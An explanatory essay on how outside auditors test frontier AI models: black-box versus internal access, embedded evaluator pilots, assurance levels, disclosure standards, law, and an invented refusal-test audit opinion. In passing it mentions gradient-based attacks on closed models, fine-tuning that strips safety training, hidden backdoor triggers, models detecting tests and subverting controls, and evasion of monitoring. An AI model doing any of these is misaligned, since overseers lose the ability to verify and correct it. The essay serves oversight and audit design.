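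| Interactive proof | The claimed rate is probably within a chosen tolerance of the model's true rate for one source of requests | A model that stays fixed and graders who almost always agree |

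## Access to internals and the wording of the audit opinion

In the invented refusal test, an auditor cannot learn some things from queries alone, such as whether the model or a separate filter produced a refusal. Auditors disagree about whether they need to know this.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries are not enough:

1. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors fall back on rules of thumb about which ones matter.
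2. Auditors can't study the parts of the system separately.
3. The results depend on how auditors design the queries, and a developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on them without fixing the flaw.
4. Explanations based on queries are unreliable, and a language model's own account of a decision often doesn't match how it reached it.
5. Queries give little help with repairs. A developer can train the model on the failing examples, but the cause may remain.

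An auditor with the model's weights can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. The auditor can then use the gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. Some attacks on closed models also start this way. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

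The auditor can also alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and watch for failures. This may expose a fault with a rare trigger, such as the 12-letter password that random queries would almost never find. But perhaps no typed message could produce the altered activations, so the auditor still has to look for an input that causes the failure.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, tests whether a model that refuses dangerous requests could still answer them. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. If the invented developer's model gave dangerous instructions after such training, it probably already had the knowledge, unless the examples taught it. The result matters most if the weights might leak or customers can fine-tune the model.

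Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents, could help show that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to each user's politics. Querying the model can only provide more examples of it tailoring or not tailoring its answers. But if a classifier that reads the activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones after they have stated their views, Casper and colleagues would count that as stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers. The classifier may just be weak, though, so this result wouldn't be proof.

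That argument dates from 2024, when Casper and colleagues called thorough analysis of large models an open challenge. By late 2026, evaluators were using interpretability tools on leading commercial models, as in Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for the interpretability company Goodfire to analyse model internals and help monitor and debug training runs. Such work can support findings about particular behaviours, but it falls well short of a complete account of a model. Brundage and colleagues assign comprehensive interpretability research to a level of auditing they considered infeasible in January 2026.

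Auditors can use development records to answer different questions. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows the results of a developer's internal tests can also concentrate on what those tests missed.

Developers worry that deep access could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.

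### O'Neil's reply

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, rejects all five reasons. O'Neil concedes several of the facts but denies that they are flaws. An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and finding where is a job for the people who will fix it. An auditor who did both would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only fixable ones.

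O'Neil gives the example of auditing an algorithm from the health company Optum, where the point is to show whether it treats Black patients badly. O'Neil doesn't care about a system's underlying reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes a good set of discrimination tests.

O'Neil disputes the first reason outright. These audits use all the historical data O'Neil can obtain on how a system treated actual people, so they don't depend on made-up inputs or rules of thumb.

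### Where each side is right

The two sides use "black box" differently. O'Neil gets records of real decisions from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists on them, while an outsider with an ordinary account has no such records. O'Neil's reply therefore supports auditing without weights or source code, but it also strengthens the case for access to documents and data.

| Audit question | Most useful evidence |
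|---|---|
| Did the system treat two groups differently last year? | Records of real decisions |
| How often does it refuse a stated kind of request? | Random queries |
| Does a rare trigger switch off its safeguards? | Internal access, though no method guarantees an answer |
| What could it do if someone removed its safeguards? | Fine-tuning, or a version without them |
| Did the original test follow its specification? | The code, logs and stored replies |
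| Which part needs repair? | Separate access to each part, and internals |

O'Neil is right about the first question, and an auditor can answer the second without seeing inside the model. For the other four, Casper and colleagues have the better case. An unreleased model has no historical records, and such records can't show how a model will respond to attacks nobody has tried. One commenter on O'Neil's post also worried that ambiguities and confounding factors in the data would need interpretation.

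Ignoring a system's reasoning is sensible when future cases resemble past ones and the system can't detect that it is being tested. Both conditions may hold for a hiring algorithm, but a language model may be able to detect tests.

### Auditors inside the companies

In 2026, two leading developers began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

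Redactions can remove much of what a reader would need to check a conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust METR for many of the reasons behind those conclusions.

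Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he then asked for a confidential copy.

Redactions weakened an earlier METR study of four companies far less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An audit report needs such a statement because readers can't judge the importance of evidence they can't see.

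In November 2026, OpenAI named four assessors for its embedded assessment pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

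| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
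| Other limits on publication | Information from staff discussions needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may disclose | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access.

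METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is also closer to engineering than to auditing by O'Neil's definition.

### Confirming an assessment or making a new one

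The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and testing the same claim by another method. To confirm an assessment, an outsider may repeat the developer's tests, examine their design, or check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. But a review of the design can't find a bug that appears only when the code runs, and a review of the argument may rely on documents that describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it works in practice.

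A reviewer can confirm a report's conclusion and still disagree with part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Rebuilding the invented refusal test from its specification is a confirmation, while sending the model new requests about the same harms is an independent test. An independent test can reveal problems that the developer's own test would never find, but if its result differs from the developer's, both may be correct, because the tests may measure different things. An audit opinion should therefore report the results of the confirmation and the independent test separately.

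### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and can rule out more kinds of error and deception.

| Level | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of queries, interviews and written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
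| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial internal access, training records and repeats of internal tests | The company's evaluations are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
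| AAL-4, very high | Checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

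An outsider with an ordinary account doesn't reach even AAL-1, where auditors can see the model's written reasoning and token probabilities, switch safety filters on and off, and interview key staff. Auditors at that level still take most of the company's statements on trust. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) asked the company to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers at the time.

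The levels also apply to particular conclusions at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to the model or its filters can make an audit misleading within days. An outside auditor may not notice such a change, so a fixed expiry date is probably more practical for them.

### What an audit report should disclose

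Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of the context behind an evaluation. It covers six features:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date
- how they carried out the evaluation and interpreted the scores
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
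- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

The card should also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed each feature, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what they evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid. Developers testing their own models wrote many of the reports and may have thought their access too obvious to mention. But four of the seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute scored 0 for access, and all seven scored 0 for how auditors were chosen and paid.

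Like the scores for benchmark papers, these scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. An auditor who altered test items should also state whether the audit passed the six checks Li and colleagues propose for that method.

### What the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028. Requiring an annual audit doesn't by itself settle what the auditor may see. Unless the law or the rules under it say more, an auditor might meet the requirement by reading documents for a week or by spending months inside the company, and the two audits would support very different conclusions.

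European law is more explicit about access in other fields. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) write in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms and gives auditors access to source code and all relevant data. They add that the outside assessments required for high-risk medical devices often include reviews of algorithms and training data.

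Rules about access don't guarantee a useful public report. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, standards and companies' own policies, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

### An opinion on the invented example

Suppose the invented developer published its one-sentence description as version 1.0 and never answered the seven open questions, so the auditor had to choose the missing settings. The rebuild produced 372 refusals on the original 400 requests. The auditor also drew 600 requests at random from a pool of 20,000 written for the audit, and people judged every reply. The model refused 570. (All these details are invented.)

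It would be tempting to write:

> The audit confirms that the model is safe.

The evidence supports something longer and much narrower:

> The auditor examined version 1.0 of the developer's refusal test, which leaves seven settings undefined. The auditor chose these settings: each request was sent alone, as an ordinary user message, at temperature zero, with a limit of 4,000 tokens and no stop sequences, and the grader read the whole reply and did not count empty replies as refusals. The auditor queried the service through customer accounts from 2 to 13 November and did not have the developer's code, stored replies or model weights. The reported score of 97.0% is arithmetically consistent with 388 refusals in 400 requests. The auditor's rebuild of the test gave 372 refusals (93.0%), or 382 (95.5%) if empty replies count as refusals, and the auditor cannot explain the remaining difference.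 The service also failed to refuse 30 of 600 requests drawn at random from the auditor's pool, so with 95% confidence its failure rate on that pool was between 3.4% and 7.1%. The auditor did not test other languages, conversations of several messages or use with tools, and did not assess how much harm each failure could do. The auditor cannot confirm that the original run took place or which version of the model answered the queries. These results do not establish that the model is safe to release. This opinion expires on 31 January.

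The opinion refers to "the service" because a filter may have produced some of the refusals. It also doesn't state that the reported score is wrong, because the lower end of the interval, 3.4%, is above the developer's 3.0% failure rate but the two figures come from different requests. The developer could close one of the gaps with a technical proof that the original run took place.

More access would let the auditor add specific findings. The results in this table are invented too.

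| Added access | Finding the auditor could add |
|---|---|
| The developer's stored replies | Under the auditor's scoring rule, the original replies contain 378 refusals |
| A switch for the safety filter | With the filter off, the model refused 310 of the 400 requests |
| Permission to fine-tune | After training on 100 harmful examples, the model refused only 20 of the 400 requests |
| Records of real use | Reviewers found 18 harmful answers in 2,000 randomly chosen conversations |

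The four findings would give a regulator a much better basis for deciding whether to allow the release, but even together they wouldn't justify the sentence "the model is safe".

### When no conclusion is possible

Sometimes the auditor should decline to give a conclusion, which financial auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. Suppose a regulator requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the 400 requests in the developer's test. In the rebuild, the model passes with 95.5% if empty replies count as refusals and fails with 93.0% if they don't. Version 1.0 doesn't settle which count is correct, so the auditor can't say whether the model meets the requirement. If the auditor chose one reading and reported only that result, readers wouldn't know that the choice had decided it.

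The auditor should also decline if the grader's verdicts are almost unrelated to the truth, or if the claim concerns a named model and nobody can show that the service was running it. More queries wouldn't help in either case.

Restricted access can have the same effect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for its work at OpenAI, including whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo's agreement allows it to explain publicly which limits were responsible.

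A disclaimer should cover only the claims that the evidence can't settle. Suppose the invented developer had also promised that its model never gives instructions for making nerve agents, and the auditor obtained confirmed instructions from the model. The auditor should report that failure and limit the disclaimer to the refusal rate.

A disclaimer should also name the evidence that would resolve the question. For the 95% requirement, a written rule on empty replies would be enough. A developer that expects a bad result might prefer to withhold such evidence and describe the outcome as "no adverse findings". A regulator can remove the advantage of withholding it by presuming non-compliance when an audit reaches no conclusion.
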